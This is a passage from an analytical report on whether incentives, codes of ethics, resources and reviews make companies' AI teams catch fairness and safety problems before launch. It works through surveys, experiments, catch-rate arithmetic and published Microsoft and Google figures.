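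Employees who are rewarded for preventing harm may exaggerate how much they prevented. To check such claims, the company can require a record from before the launch and have someone else repeat the test. It should also give credit for careful tests that find nothing. If only two of ten products have a serious problem, a reviewer assigned to the other eight can do excellent work and never find one. Rewarding only discoveries would encourage her to exaggerate small problems or avoid well-built products.

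### Protecting someone who delays a launch

Giving an engineer credit for raising a fairness problem may not be enough if the delay also costs her colleagues their bonuses. Once the company accepts her objection, it should extend the deadline in everyone's goals by however long the repair takes. If retraining takes five weeks and the product is eight weeks late, the team is still accountable for the other three. This gives the team less reason to resent her and prevents people from blaming ordinary delays on the fairness problem.

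Someone with no stake in the launch should also review her rating. If the rating drops in the year after she raised a concern, her manager should have to explain the drop to that reviewer with evidence unrelated to the concern. This protection should also cover people who raised concerns in good faith but turned out to be wrong, because otherwise only people who are certain will speak up. It should not guarantee a good rating, because then an employee who expected a poor review could file an objection to avoid it.

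The company can also check for retaliation across all such cases, but small numbers will limit what it learns. Suppose 12 people raised serious concerns last year and none was promoted, when the usual rate is 15 percent. Even with fair treatment, this would happen about one time in seven, so the company would also have to read the 12 files.

When an objection threatens a senior executive's plans, a second review of an employee's rating may offer little protection. Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed possible remedies. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, with whistleblower protections for individual employees and no one able to overrule the veto. An absolute veto would also let a mistaken reviewer stop a system, so few companies are likely to grant it. The groups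 also saw that employees would not speak candidly at open meetings unless they already had protection.

*Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* (Rakova, 2021) reported that some interviewees described stress from the work and that a number left their organizations within about a year. The essay also cited Google's recent firing of Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, amid controversy over its dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. The departures may have had many causes, but employees deciding whether to raise a concern will notice what happened to the last person who raised one. If someone delayed a launch and was promoted the following year, the company can help by publishing an account of it with that person's consent.

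## Whether incentives change what teams do

The pay schemes at Microsoft and Meta had no comparison group of similar staff without the incentive, so nobody can tell whether the schemes led staff to build safer products. One survey has tried to make this comparison across many companies, and a few experiments have randomly assigned rewards, reminders or ethical codes to software engineers.

### A survey of people in product roles

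*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025; final version published June 2026) combines 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people. The interviewees were product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies. About half of the survey respondents were also product managers, and the rest had jobs such as product marketing and design. All of them used generative AI at work or built it into products.

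The survey listed eight practices and asked respondents which ones they followed. The researchers divided the practices into those one person can do with little effort and those that need resources or other people's support.

| Practice | Share who do it | Resources needed | Significantly more common where incentives are clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low | No |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% | High | Yes |
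| Asking about a model's data and limitations | 38.3% | Low | Yes |
| Documenting models and data | 30.7% | Low | No |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | High | Yes |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% | High | Yes |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | High | Yes |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make a system misbehave) | 14.2% | High | Yes |

Another 19.8 percent did none of these. The question was about what people do "when using gen AI tools", so a marketer who keeps customers' names out of a chatbot counts as protecting privacy. Only a fifth of respondents worked in information technology. The share of AI products that someone tested for bias could therefore be much higher or lower than the survey's 30.0 percent.

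When asked in the survey what made responsible use difficult, 37 percent of respondents named a lack of incentives. More named unclear expectations about what responsibility looks like (77 percent), a lack of resources or tools (46 percent) and a lack of training (39 percent). These figures are rough, because the 77 percent who named unclear expectations and the 27 percent who reported no difficulties add up to more than 100 percent. Either a dozen or more people gave contradictory answers or the published table contains an error.

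In the interviews, a product manager whom the researchers call Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that stopping a launch without telling people how to proceed was therefore a disaster. Another, Jack, said everyone watches OKRs and KPIs that are all about growth and speed, and that management would have to tell employees it will measure them on responsibility.

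They also make it harder to decide whom to reward. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed saw product managers as the decision-makers. But the product managers in this study mostly thought they upheld standards set by senior leaders, and some at large companies assumed another team had already dealt with the matter. A bonus won't do much if its recipient believes someone else makes the decision. Clear duties may also make it easier to speak up. Survey respondents who were unsure what their company expected of them reported more discomfort about raising a concern (3.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.85 for the others).

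### What an odds ratio of 14 means

Respondents also reported whether their organization's leaders had expressed commitment to responsible AI, and whether the organization had a set of principles, a policy on generative AI, or clear incentives. Smith and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome differ with several conditions, and adjusted for company size and industry.

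| Condition at the organization | Odds ratios for the eight practices |
|---|---|
| Committed leaders | 1.94 to 4.42 |
| Principles | 1.83 (privacy) to 7.06 (training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (adversarial testing) |
| Clear incentives | 1.55 for privacy and for documentation, neither significant; 1.87 to 4.14 for the other six |

The largest of these numbers is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of a practice, not its probability. If p is the probability that someone does adversarial testing, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of people who do it for each person who doesn't. The paper is therefore wrong to describe the practice as "up to fourteen times more likely".

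Suppose 5 percent of people at organizations without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives 0.76, and to turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by one plus themselves: 0.76/1.76 = 0.43. The share rises from 5 to 43 percent, which is 8.6 times as high. From a higher starting point, the same odds ratio means a smaller multiple:

| Share without the condition | Share with an odds ratio of 1.87 | With 4.14 | With 14.44 |
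|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% | 43% |
| 15% | 25% | 42% | 72% |
| 30% | 44% | 64% | 86% |
| 50% | 65% | 81% | 94% |

An odds ratio of 14.44 would raise a share of 50 percent to about 94 percent, which is less than double. The paper's abstract also attributes the fourteenfold figure to leadership and principles, but it is the result for policies.

A few different answers could also have changed the figure substantially, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents did any adversarial testing. Suppose half of the respondents had a policy, and 40 of the 43 testers were among them. The odds ratio, before adjusting for size and industry, would be about 18. If three of those 40 had instead worked at organizations without a policy, it would be about 8. The comparison group is also unclear. The researchers describe the baseline as people with none of the four conditions, but their results list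 "none of the above" as a separate condition with its own odds ratios.

The highest odds ratio for incentives, 4.14, would raise a practice's prevalence from 30 to 64 percent, which is still a large difference. Smith and colleagues conclude that demanding practices need incentives, while individuals can adopt some easy ones without them. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The two practices that fell short of statistical significance had odds ratios of 1.55, and the lowest significant ratio was 1.87. Chance could easily account for a difference that small. One of the three easy practices, asking about a model's data, was also more common where incentives were clear.

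### What one round of answers can't show

People answered the survey's questions about incentives and practices at the same time, so there are several possible explanations for why the two go together. One is that both depend on the product. Suppose 300 people in the same industry take the survey, and incentives have no effect on anyone. A hundred build high-risk products such as hiring tools, and 60 percent of them have incentives and 60 percent test for bias. The other 200 build low-risk products, and 20 percent of them have incentives and 20 percent test for bias. Within each group, people with incentives test exactly as often as people without.

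With the groups combined, 44 percent of the 100 people with incentives test for bias (36 high-risk developers and 8 low-risk ones), compared with 28 percent of the 200 without incentives (24 high-risk and 32 low-risk). The odds ratio is 2.0, within the range the survey found, even though the incentives had no effect. Adjusting for industry and company size wouldn't remove this association, because a single software company can make both a hiring tool and a spelling checker.

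Doing the work could also make people more likely to report policies and incentives for it. An engineer who runs bias tests has probably read her company's policy on them and noticed whether anyone rewards the work. A colleague under the same policy who never runs the tests may not know it exists, and so would report no policy and no testing. People who want to appear responsible may also tick more boxes in both lists.

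Even if the incentives did cause the practices, a company wouldn't know which incentives to copy, because the survey let respondents decide what counted as a clear incentive. It could be a bonus, a line in a performance review or praise from a manager. The researchers note that they relied on people's own reports and did not observe anyone at work. They also received funding from Google, and a large technology company in California distributed their first call for interviewees but did not see the data.

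Surveying the same people before and after their employers introduced an incentive would help show whether the incentive or the fairness work came first. It wouldn't settle whether the incentive caused the work, because companies often start rewarding fairness work just after a scandal or a change of leadership, and either could also lead teams to do more of it.

### Four hundred engineers and a biased dataset

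Random assignment avoids these problems because chance alone decides who gets the incentive. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) used it with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were in a training course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers hired online. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's math ability from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The researchers then used the algorithms to make predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores on an international test were known.

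The researchers assigned each engineer to one of four groups:

- The first group received biased training data, from a sample in which people tended to fit stereotypes about who is good at math.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the biased data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a plainly written paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

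The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group, as they describe in a preregistered plan with the same main title, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019). Students had either a high or a low accuracy threshold to pass the assignment, and either more or less extra credit for improving beyond it. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The experiment therefore compared stronger rewards with weaker ones and had no group without a reward for doing well.

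No one earned a reward for fairness itself, but the researchers measured accuracy on a representative group of people, so an engineer whose algorithm underrated women would lose points. Few companies can target a reward this well. If the screening company paid its engineers for accurately predicting employers' past decisions, it would be paying them to reproduce any prejudice in those decisions.

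Cowgill and colleagues found that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and that engineers with representative data produced less of it. About a third of the benefit of better data came from changes in the engineers' own behavior. Engineers with better data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the rewards.

The researchers' explanation is that an hour of work achieves more with good data. Suppose an engineer earns $2 for each point of error she removes and wouldn't work another hour for less than $4. With good data, an extra hour removes three points and earns her $6, so she works it. With bad data, it removes one point and earns her $2, so she stops. A company that looked only at the engineer with bad data would conclude that bonuses don't work.

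### A reminder, and advice that few followed

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Bias here means the average error, and variance measures how much predictions scatter around their own average. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a group of women would actually score 270, and different engineers' algorithms predict 260 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error falls to 10² + 15² = 325. The algorithms are more accurate, and fewer of them are far off. A company that checked only overall accuracy would think the reminder had worked, even though the algorithms still underrate the women by 10 points on average.

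Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers didn't choose at random who would understand the paper. Those who did may have been better programmers, so the paper may not explain their success. A company that hands out a guide to fairness corrections should at least check whether people can apply it, perhaps by having them fix a model with a known fault.

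The researchers also tested whether bias came from the engineers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased code. Engineers of the same sex tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's algorithms improved accuracy. Hiring more women for the screening team might therefore improve its models without making any one engineer's work fairer, and the team would still need to test for the career-gap penalty.

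The summary by Cowgill and colleagues is four pages long and gives few effect sizes, so a company can't use it to work out how much extra pay would be worth offering. The participants were also fairly inexperienced. Those in the course had worked for an average of 1.2 years and the freelancers for 3.9. The researchers had originally planned to hire 200 freelancers. No participant was under pressure from a product manager to finish the model, whereas an engineer in a company might want to spend more hours on good data and not be allowed to.

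### Showing developers a code of ethics

A written code of ethics costs much less than better data. Two experiments tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, changes what people say they would do.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short dilemmas, based mostly on real cases. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

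The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43 percent) would have built the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38 percent). Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behavior was probably or definitely important for success in an organization.

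With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The margin of error on that five-point difference is about 19 points, so the code might have reduced the share willing to cheat by as much as 13 points or increased it by as much as 24. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code's text adds to a general statement. Most participants had probably skimmed codes like this before. Among the 51 professionals who knew of the ACM, 39 knew it had a code.

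Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, tested the same idea on 225 IT students and professionals, using a multimedia version of the code. They again found no measurable difference between the answers of people who had seen it and those who hadn't. They describe their version as passive and suggest testing more active ways of teaching a code. In other fields, however, McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

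News of a real scandal may influence decisions more than a code of ethics does. When the researchers asked students afterwards whether they had recognized any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of those 19 would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and only one professional mentioned the case, so the pattern justifies an experiment but doesn't establish an effect. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* proposes teaching with memorable stories, which fits this pattern.

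### Principles in the survey and codes in the experiments

In the survey, written principles were associated with more of every practice, with odds ratios up to 7.06, but in the experiments, a code of ethics had no measurable effect. Both results make sense if principles mostly accompany these practices rather than cause them. Smith and colleagues suggest this explanation for the 7.06, since a company that publishes principles may introduce training as part of the same plan. Their interviewees also said that principles helped when leaders supported them, and one described a "void" between companies' documents and what they do.

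The experiments may have tested something weaker than an employer's own principles, which can affect someone's career in a way that a professional society's code on a web page can't. Still, a company that wants more bias testing would be unwise to expect it from a better-worded document.

Rules look more promising in the survey, where policies have the largest single odds ratio, but nobody has tested them by random assignment. Nobody has tested leadership that way either. An experimenter can't easily give half of a company's teams a committed chief executive, but could have the chief executive ask a random half of the teams about their bias tests every month, and count how many tests each half runs.

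At least one good experiment has tested resources. It found that better data reduced bias directly and made people work harder, while written advice mostly went unused. This agrees with the survey, where more people named uncertainty about what responsibility looks like, or a lack of resources or tools, than a lack of incentives. The trial of Farsight at Google also found that a tool helped more than a document, although the trial measured the harms people listed and offered no reward for listing them.

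### Rewards on their own

None of this evidence shows that rewards are useless without the other conditions. Cowgill and colleagues came closest to testing this, and found that a given reward achieved more with good data. The survey can't add much, because Smith and colleagues estimated a separate odds ratio for each condition and didn't estimate whether incentives matter more where leaders are committed or a policy exists.

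The experiment does suggest that the screening company should pay for better data and a fresh set of paired applications before it offers the team a bonus for lowering the career-gap penalty. If the only training data are employers' past decisions and the team has no budget to collect anything else, the engineers may work hard for a week or two and then find that each further hour achieves little. If the bonus is large, they may start gaming the test instead. With better data and new paired applications, the same bonus can encourage useful work.

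Resources may also help less than expected if people aren't rewarded for using them. In a company that promotes people for launches, an engineer with excellent data still has to justify spending a week on it. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because all the participants earned something for accuracy and the researchers gave none of them a competing task.

A company could test rewards and resources together by extending the randomized trial of fairness targets described earlier. It would tie the target to bonuses and give half the teams in each group extra data and testing time. Suppose outside testers then find an average of 10 serious problems in the products of teams with neither, 9 with the reward alone, 7 with the resources alone and 4 with both. The reward would then prevent an average of one problem by itself and three when teams also have the resources.

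Measuring that difference takes many teams. With N teams divided equally among the four groups and a standard deviation of σ problems between products, its margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × 4σ/√N

If σ is 4 and the company has 40 teams, the margin is about 5 problems, which is too large to detect a difference of two. Reducing the margin to 2 would take about 250 teams. Few companies have that many teams working on AI products, so several companies would have to run the same experiment and share the results.

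## Measuring how many concerns are caught before launch

Companies that want to pool the results of an experiment have to count the same things. The pre-launch catch rate is a natural candidate. For a fixed period, such as development plus the first year after launch, it is:

catch rate = B / (B + A)

B is the number of concerns the company found before launch, and A is the number that anyone found afterwards.

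If the screening company finds 40 concerns before launch and 20 more emerge in the following year, the rate is 40/60, or 67 percent. If its next product has 90 concerns before launch and 20 after, the rate rises to 82 percent, even though just as many concerns reached customers. If the additional 50 are things like unclear labels on the recruiter's screen, the reviewers may have found nothing more that would have hurt an applicant.

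The rate can also fall when a product gets better. A team that chooses good training data prevents some problems, which leaves fewer for reviewers to find. With 10 concerns before launch and 8 after, the rate is only 56 percent, although fewer than half as many got through. The company should therefore publish both counts along with the rate. It should keep the rate out of bonuses, since targets can lead people to stop recording problems.

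### What counts as a concern, and when launch begins

To avoid double counting, the company can treat problems with the same underlying cause as one concern. A possible harm in an impact assessment should count only after someone confirms that the product causes it. Otherwise, a team could raise its catch rate by listing more harms. Vague unease, like that of OpenAI's testers before the sycophantic update, shouldn't count until someone identifies the problem.

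Finding a concern helps applicants only if the team also fixes it. If the screening team finds 40 of 60 concerns before launch and fixes 25 of them by then, its catch rate is 67 percent, but its pre-launch fix rate is 42 percent.

The launch date can be unclear when a product is released in phases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the phased release of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and schedule meetings. A limited group of users got it in late March 2026, and general release followed in June. If a team finds 30 concerns before a preview like this, 10 during it and 10 after general release, counting the preview as the launch gives a catch rate of 60 percent, while counting the general release gives 80 percent. The earlier date is better for the screening tool, because a hospital in a preview would already be rejecting real applicants.

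### Severity and equal follow-up

Severity weights keep trivial finds from dominating the rate. The two products with 40 and 90 concerns before launch might break down like this:

| Severity | Weight | Before launch, first product | Before launch, second product | After launch, each product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 24 | 74 | 8 |
| Moderate | 3 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Severe | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
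| Weighted total | | 100 | 150 | 79 |

The weighted rate rises from 56 percent (100/179) to 66 percent (150/229), instead of from 67 to 82 percent. The 50 minor finds still raise it by an amount that depends on the weights. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, it would rise only from 48 to 51 percent. Nobody can prove that one set of weights is right, so the company should choose them before counting and report the severe concerns separately. Both teams caught four of nine severe concerns, or 44 percent.

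Nine concerns are too few to give a precise rate. Even if each were an independent test of the team's skill, the 95 percent range would run from about 19 to 73 percent. A company would need to combine data from many products before it could tell whether its rate for severe concerns had changed.

Someone also has to decide which concerns are severe, and the people who rated possible harms for the Farsight experiment hardly agreed with one another. Whoever rates severity shouldn't know whether a concern surfaced before or after launch, because a rater who wants the team to look good may call early finds severe and later ones minor.

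Products also need the same length of follow-up after launch for their rates to be comparable. Suppose two tools each had 40 concerns caught before launch, and each has a total of 8 found within three months after launch and 20 within a year. If one launched at the start of January and the other at the start of October, the shares caught before launch would be 67 and 83 percent at the end of December, even though the tools are equally good. The company should compare both at three months, or wait until both have been out for a year.

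Products tracked for the same length of time after launch may not get the same scrutiny. A tool used by two hospitals will attract fewer complaints than one used by 200. If the company opens a complaint form for rejected applicants in July, it will probably receive more concerns after launch and its catch rate will fall, whereas a company that never looked for problems after launch would have a perfect rate.

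### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A team can estimate how many concerns remain undetected by comparing two independent reviews of the same product. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 concerns in the screening tool and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 percent. If she finds 40 percent of all concerns, then her 20 are 40 percent of a total of 50. As a formula:

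estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of concerns each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 of an estimated 50 concerns, so an estimated 12 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Its approximate standard error is:

√[ n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) / m³ ] = √[ 30 × 20 × 18 × 8 / 1,728 ] = 7.1

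The 95 percent margin is about 14, so the total is plausibly between 38, the number already known, and 64. Even this wide range is useful to a manager who assumed that two reviews had found everything.

The method depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The reviewers work independently.** If they compare notes and end up with 18 concerns in common, the estimate falls to 33, and the product looks almost fully checked. Two runs of the same language model would have a similar problem, because they are likely to miss the same things.
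- **All concerns are about equally easy to find.** Suppose the tool has 30 obvious concerns and 50 subtle ones, and each reviewer finds 80 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Each finds 29, with about 20 in common, for an estimate of 42. The real total is 80.
- **The reviewers look for the same kinds of problem.** If one specializes in privacy and the other in fairness, they might have only four concerns in common. The estimate would be 150, mostly because of their different training.
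- **The product doesn't change between reviews.** If the team fixes some of the first reviewer's concerns before the second one starts, she can't find them. The overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.
- **Someone matches the concerns correctly.** One reviewer may write "parents returning to work score low" and the other "employment gaps reduce the score". If nobody notices that two such pairs are the same, the overlap drops to 10 and the estimate rises to 60.
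- **The concerns are real.** If five of the first reviewer's finds and three of the second's are false alarms that the other didn't raise, the correct estimate is 25 × 17 / 12, or about 35.

The second failure is probably the most dangerous, because it is common and makes a product look safer than it is. For example, it may not occur to either reviewer to test the tool with applications from people who use screen readers, and the overlap between their findings would not reveal the omission. The company can check the estimate against the number of concerns found later. If the two reviews implied 12 remaining concerns and 20 come to light within a year, the estimate was too low.

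Another check is to give reviewers a product with known faults. The screening company could keep an old version of its tool that has ten confirmed problems, including the career-gap penalty, and ask a new reviewer to examine it. If she finds seven, that is some evidence of how well she would detect similar faults, but little evidence of how well she would detect unfamiliar ones.

### What Microsoft and Google publish

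A company could publish how many products it reviewed, how many it changed as a result, and how many launches it delayed or refused. The number reviewed is much easier to find than the other figures. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and its 2026 successor both include the number of cases reviewed. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and *Progress Report* (2026) describe its reviews and give figures for some related work.

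| Published figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: more than 1,300 generative AI cases submitted for expert guidance | 2024 | Activity |
| Microsoft: nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity |
| Microsoft: 67 operations by its AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses | 2024 | Activity |
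| Microsoft: more than 100 such operations | 2025 | Activity |
| Google: more than 300 research papers; 19,000 security professionals who assessed their own organizations' risks | Up to February 2025 | Activity |
| Google: more than 350 exercises by its content red team | 2025 | Activity |
| Microsoft: 75 percent less harmful content on average from its Phi-3 models after repeated testing and repair | 2024 | Result in tests before release |
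| Microsoft: more than 600 AI safety or security cases from over 11,000 submissions | 2025 | Problems reported or discovered, many of them unconfirmed |

Google listed 300 papers, 19,000 self-assessments and $120 million for AI education on a page about "outcomes". These may be worthwhile, but they don't measure whether its products became safer. Microsoft's reviews rose from 1,300 to 2,500, but that doesn't establish that it checks its products more thoroughly, because it may have released more AI features.

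The results are more informative, although narrow. In one test, Microsoft's Phi-4 multimodal model inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices, such as their personality or country of origin, in 27 percent of test prompts. An instruction not to do so cut this to 0.4 percent. A catch rate should count cases like this, where Microsoft found the problem before release and measured the effect of the fix. But other developers can build on Phi models, and the result applies only where they keep a similar instruction.

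Product changes appear mainly as case studies. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator, Microsoft noticed that it could depict children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter stricter, accepting that it would block some harmless images. In another case, outside researchers found after release that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in a standard audit log. Microsoft analyzed more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the log.

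Microsoft describes one concern caught before launch and one caught after, but this doesn't show that it catches half of them before launch, because it chose which cases to describe. The sections on release decisions in its two reports don't give the number of launches delayed or refused. According to the 2026 report, deployments in restricted categories can't proceed, and teams working on one customer-service agent halt deployment if it misses a quality standard. The number of times each has happened would be more useful than the number of reviews.

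Google's description of its launch forums has a similar gap. One forum at Google DeepMind, its AI research company, approves model releases, while other reviews cover applications. The description doesn't include how many releases they approved, changed or turned down.

Microsoft's 2,500 reviews and the 600 later cases can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Dividing the reviews by the sum of the two gives 81 percent, but that counts reviews, not concerns, and one review might turn up 15 problems and another none. The periods also differ, since the reviews ran from July 2025 to June 2026 and the cases cover calendar 2025.

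The later cases also need sorting. Microsoft classified 28 percent as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4 percent as not a safety harm, and it couldn't reproduce another 4.5 percent. That leaves about 60 percent, or 360 cases. Microsoft warns that the underlying data are noisy and may be incomplete. Most of the categories also concern security, and a job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool rejected her unfairly is unlikely to write to a company's security response center.

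Microsoft reported that all of its AI incidents in 2024 came from deliberate misuse of its products, and none from a malfunction or ordinary use. This measures a result rather than an activity, and it is encouraging if Microsoft would have noticed harm from those other causes. The career-gap penalty could affect thousands of ordinary uses without being counted as an incident, because recruiters and applicants would hardly notice it.

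### Why interviews can't supply the rate

Independent research is the obvious alternative to companies' own figures, but most of it relies on asking people about their work. Deng and colleagues counted the methods in their 161 studies, some of which used more than one:

| Method | Studies | What it could add to knowledge of catch rates |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | How teams found, missed or ignored particular concerns |
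| Surveys | 28 | How many people say they run a given check |
| Workshops | 26 | How practitioners react to a tool or procedure |
| Contextual inquiry (watching people work and asking about it) | 3 | How a team handles concerns day to day |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Whether a change affects the outcome that the researchers chose |

The interview studies averaged 27 participants and the workshops 12. Suppose a researcher asks 27 people to recall three concerns each, and they say their teams found 54 of the 81 before launch. The resulting 67 percent would not be a reliable catch rate, because several people may be describing the same scandal, most will remember dramatic cases better than routine ones, and nobody can recall a concern their company never discovered. To calculate a rate, the researcher would need a list of products, a record of the concerns in each, and an equally thorough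 search for problems after launch.

Interviews are better at explaining why a caught concern doesn't lead to a change. Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately whether ethics staff had established their practices and whether those practices affected products. They found "significant decoupling" between the two, partly because ethics staff struggled to make a convincing case about harms that hadn't happened yet. A company might therefore double its reviews and change few additional products, though the study's 26 interviews can't show how many more would change.

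Vaast's repeat interviews compared practitioners' attitudes before and after, but did not measure what reached customers. Neither these studies nor the company figures above compare catch rates before and after. Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows organizations over time.

Their review is good evidence of what researchers have learned from practitioners, but it could also have missed a study that counted concerns, because it covers only research with practitioners as participants. It would exclude, for example, an analysis of a company's launch records and customer complaints that involved no interviews.

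### What software security can and can't teach

Security teams have been counting flaws for much longer. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle builds security checks into the stages of software development. According to Microsoft, the lifecycle has for two decades included a response phase, in which staff deal with unforeseen problems and apply the lessons to later releases. Microsoft now uses it for AI too, and has added AI-specific logging requirements and a way to map possible attacks on AI agents.

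The comparison is useful because security has some of what is needed to calculate a catch rate. Microsoft publishes definitions of vulnerabilities and severity levels, and outside researchers look for flaws and have somewhere to report them. Companies seldom have similar definitions or outside reports for fairness problems.

Even so, a fall in vulnerabilities after a company adopts such a process would be hard to interpret. Microsoft's 2025 account of the lifecycle doesn't include vulnerability counts from before and after its introduction, so consider a hypothetical product. Outsiders found 120 vulnerabilities in the first year of a version built without the process and 70 in the first year of the next version, built with it. The drop is 42 percent, and the process may deserve the credit. But there are other possible explanations:

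- The new version has fewer features or fewer users, so it offers attackers less.
- Researchers have moved on to a more fashionable product.
- The company also bought better programming tools that year, which prevent some flaws automatically.
- The old version was unusually bad, which is why the company introduced the process. The next one would probably have been better anyway.
- The company now counts several related flaws as one.

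The figures also leave out the flaws that the company found before release. They may have improved because training led developers to introduce fewer flaws, while reviews caught no larger share than before. That would still benefit customers, but it would not justify hiring more reviewers.

The same difficulty will affect Microsoft's AI cases. If the 600 cases of 2025 became 900 in 2026, its products might have become less safe, or the alliance it has set up with 18 universities to search for weaknesses might have produced more reports. Microsoft could separate the two explanations by paying the same outside testers to spend the same number of hours on an old product and a new one. Comparing products whose teams had adopted a process with similar products whose teams hadn't yet, over the same months, would address several of the other explanations.

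### Introducing a review in random order

A company can set up this last comparison deliberately. Few companies could start a new review in every team at once, so some teams will have to wait. If the company chooses those teams at random, they form a fair comparison group. Managers should find this easier to accept than an experiment that gives a fairness target to only half the teams, because every team eventually gets the review.

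Suppose a company has 24 product teams, each with a release every quarter. It draws lots to divide them into four groups of six:

| Group | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No review | Review | Review | Review |
| 2 | No review | No review | Review | Review |
| 3 | No review | No review | No review | Review |
| 4 | No review | No review | No review | No review (starts in January) |

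As soon as each release comes out, outside testers who don't know which group the team is in spend 20 hours looking for problems. They report anything dangerous immediately. The company also collects complaints for the next 90 days and has someone who doesn't know the team's group rate their severity.

The main outcome should be the number of serious problems found after release. The catch rate, meaning the share of all concerns that are found before launch, is unsuitable because a new review increases the number found beforehand almost by definition. Suppose a typical team without the review finds 10 concerns before launch and 7.5 after, for a catch rate of 57 percent. If the review raises the number found before launch to 18 and the number found after stays the same, the rate climbs to 71 percent but customers are no better off. If the number found after launch also falls to 5, the rate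 is 78 percent and customers are better off.

The analysis has to allow for differences between teams and for changes that affect everyone, such as a new underlying model. A simple way to write this is:

problems after release = team's usual level + quarter's effect + d × review + chance

"Review" is 1 if the team has the review and 0 if it doesn't, so d is the change the review causes. By July–September, groups 1 and 2 have it. Suppose their average has fallen from 9 serious problems per release in January–March to 5, while the average in groups 3 and 4 has fallen from 8.5 to 7.5 without it. The reviewed teams improved by 4 and the others by 1, so the estimate is 3 fewer problems per release.

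If the change from one quarter to another has a standard deviation of 4 between teams, the margin of error on this comparison is:

1.96 × 4 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 3.2

The result would just miss statistical significance. Using all four quarters should narrow the margin, but by less than four separate experiments would, because the same teams appear each time. A company with only four teams would learn very little from such a trial alone.

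Several things could spoil the experiment. Engineers in group 4 might hear about the review and start running its checks early, which would make the review look less effective than it is. A manager might move an urgent product to the front of the line. The company should analyze each team according to the original draw, even if it started early or late.

Canceled and delayed releases can distort the results. Suppose the review stops the worst of a group's six releases. The other five will have fewer problems on average than the original six, even if the review did nothing to improve them. Stopping a bad product is a benefit, but a different one from repairing it. The company should therefore follow every project that was on the schedule in January and record which ones it changed, postponed or abandoned. These numbers are missing from Microsoft's accounts of its release decisions.

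The same design would work for a team objective instead of a review. The company shouldn't introduce both in the same order at the same time, because it couldn't tell which had worked. It should also write down the main outcome, the severity rules and the follow-up period before drawing lots, so nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.
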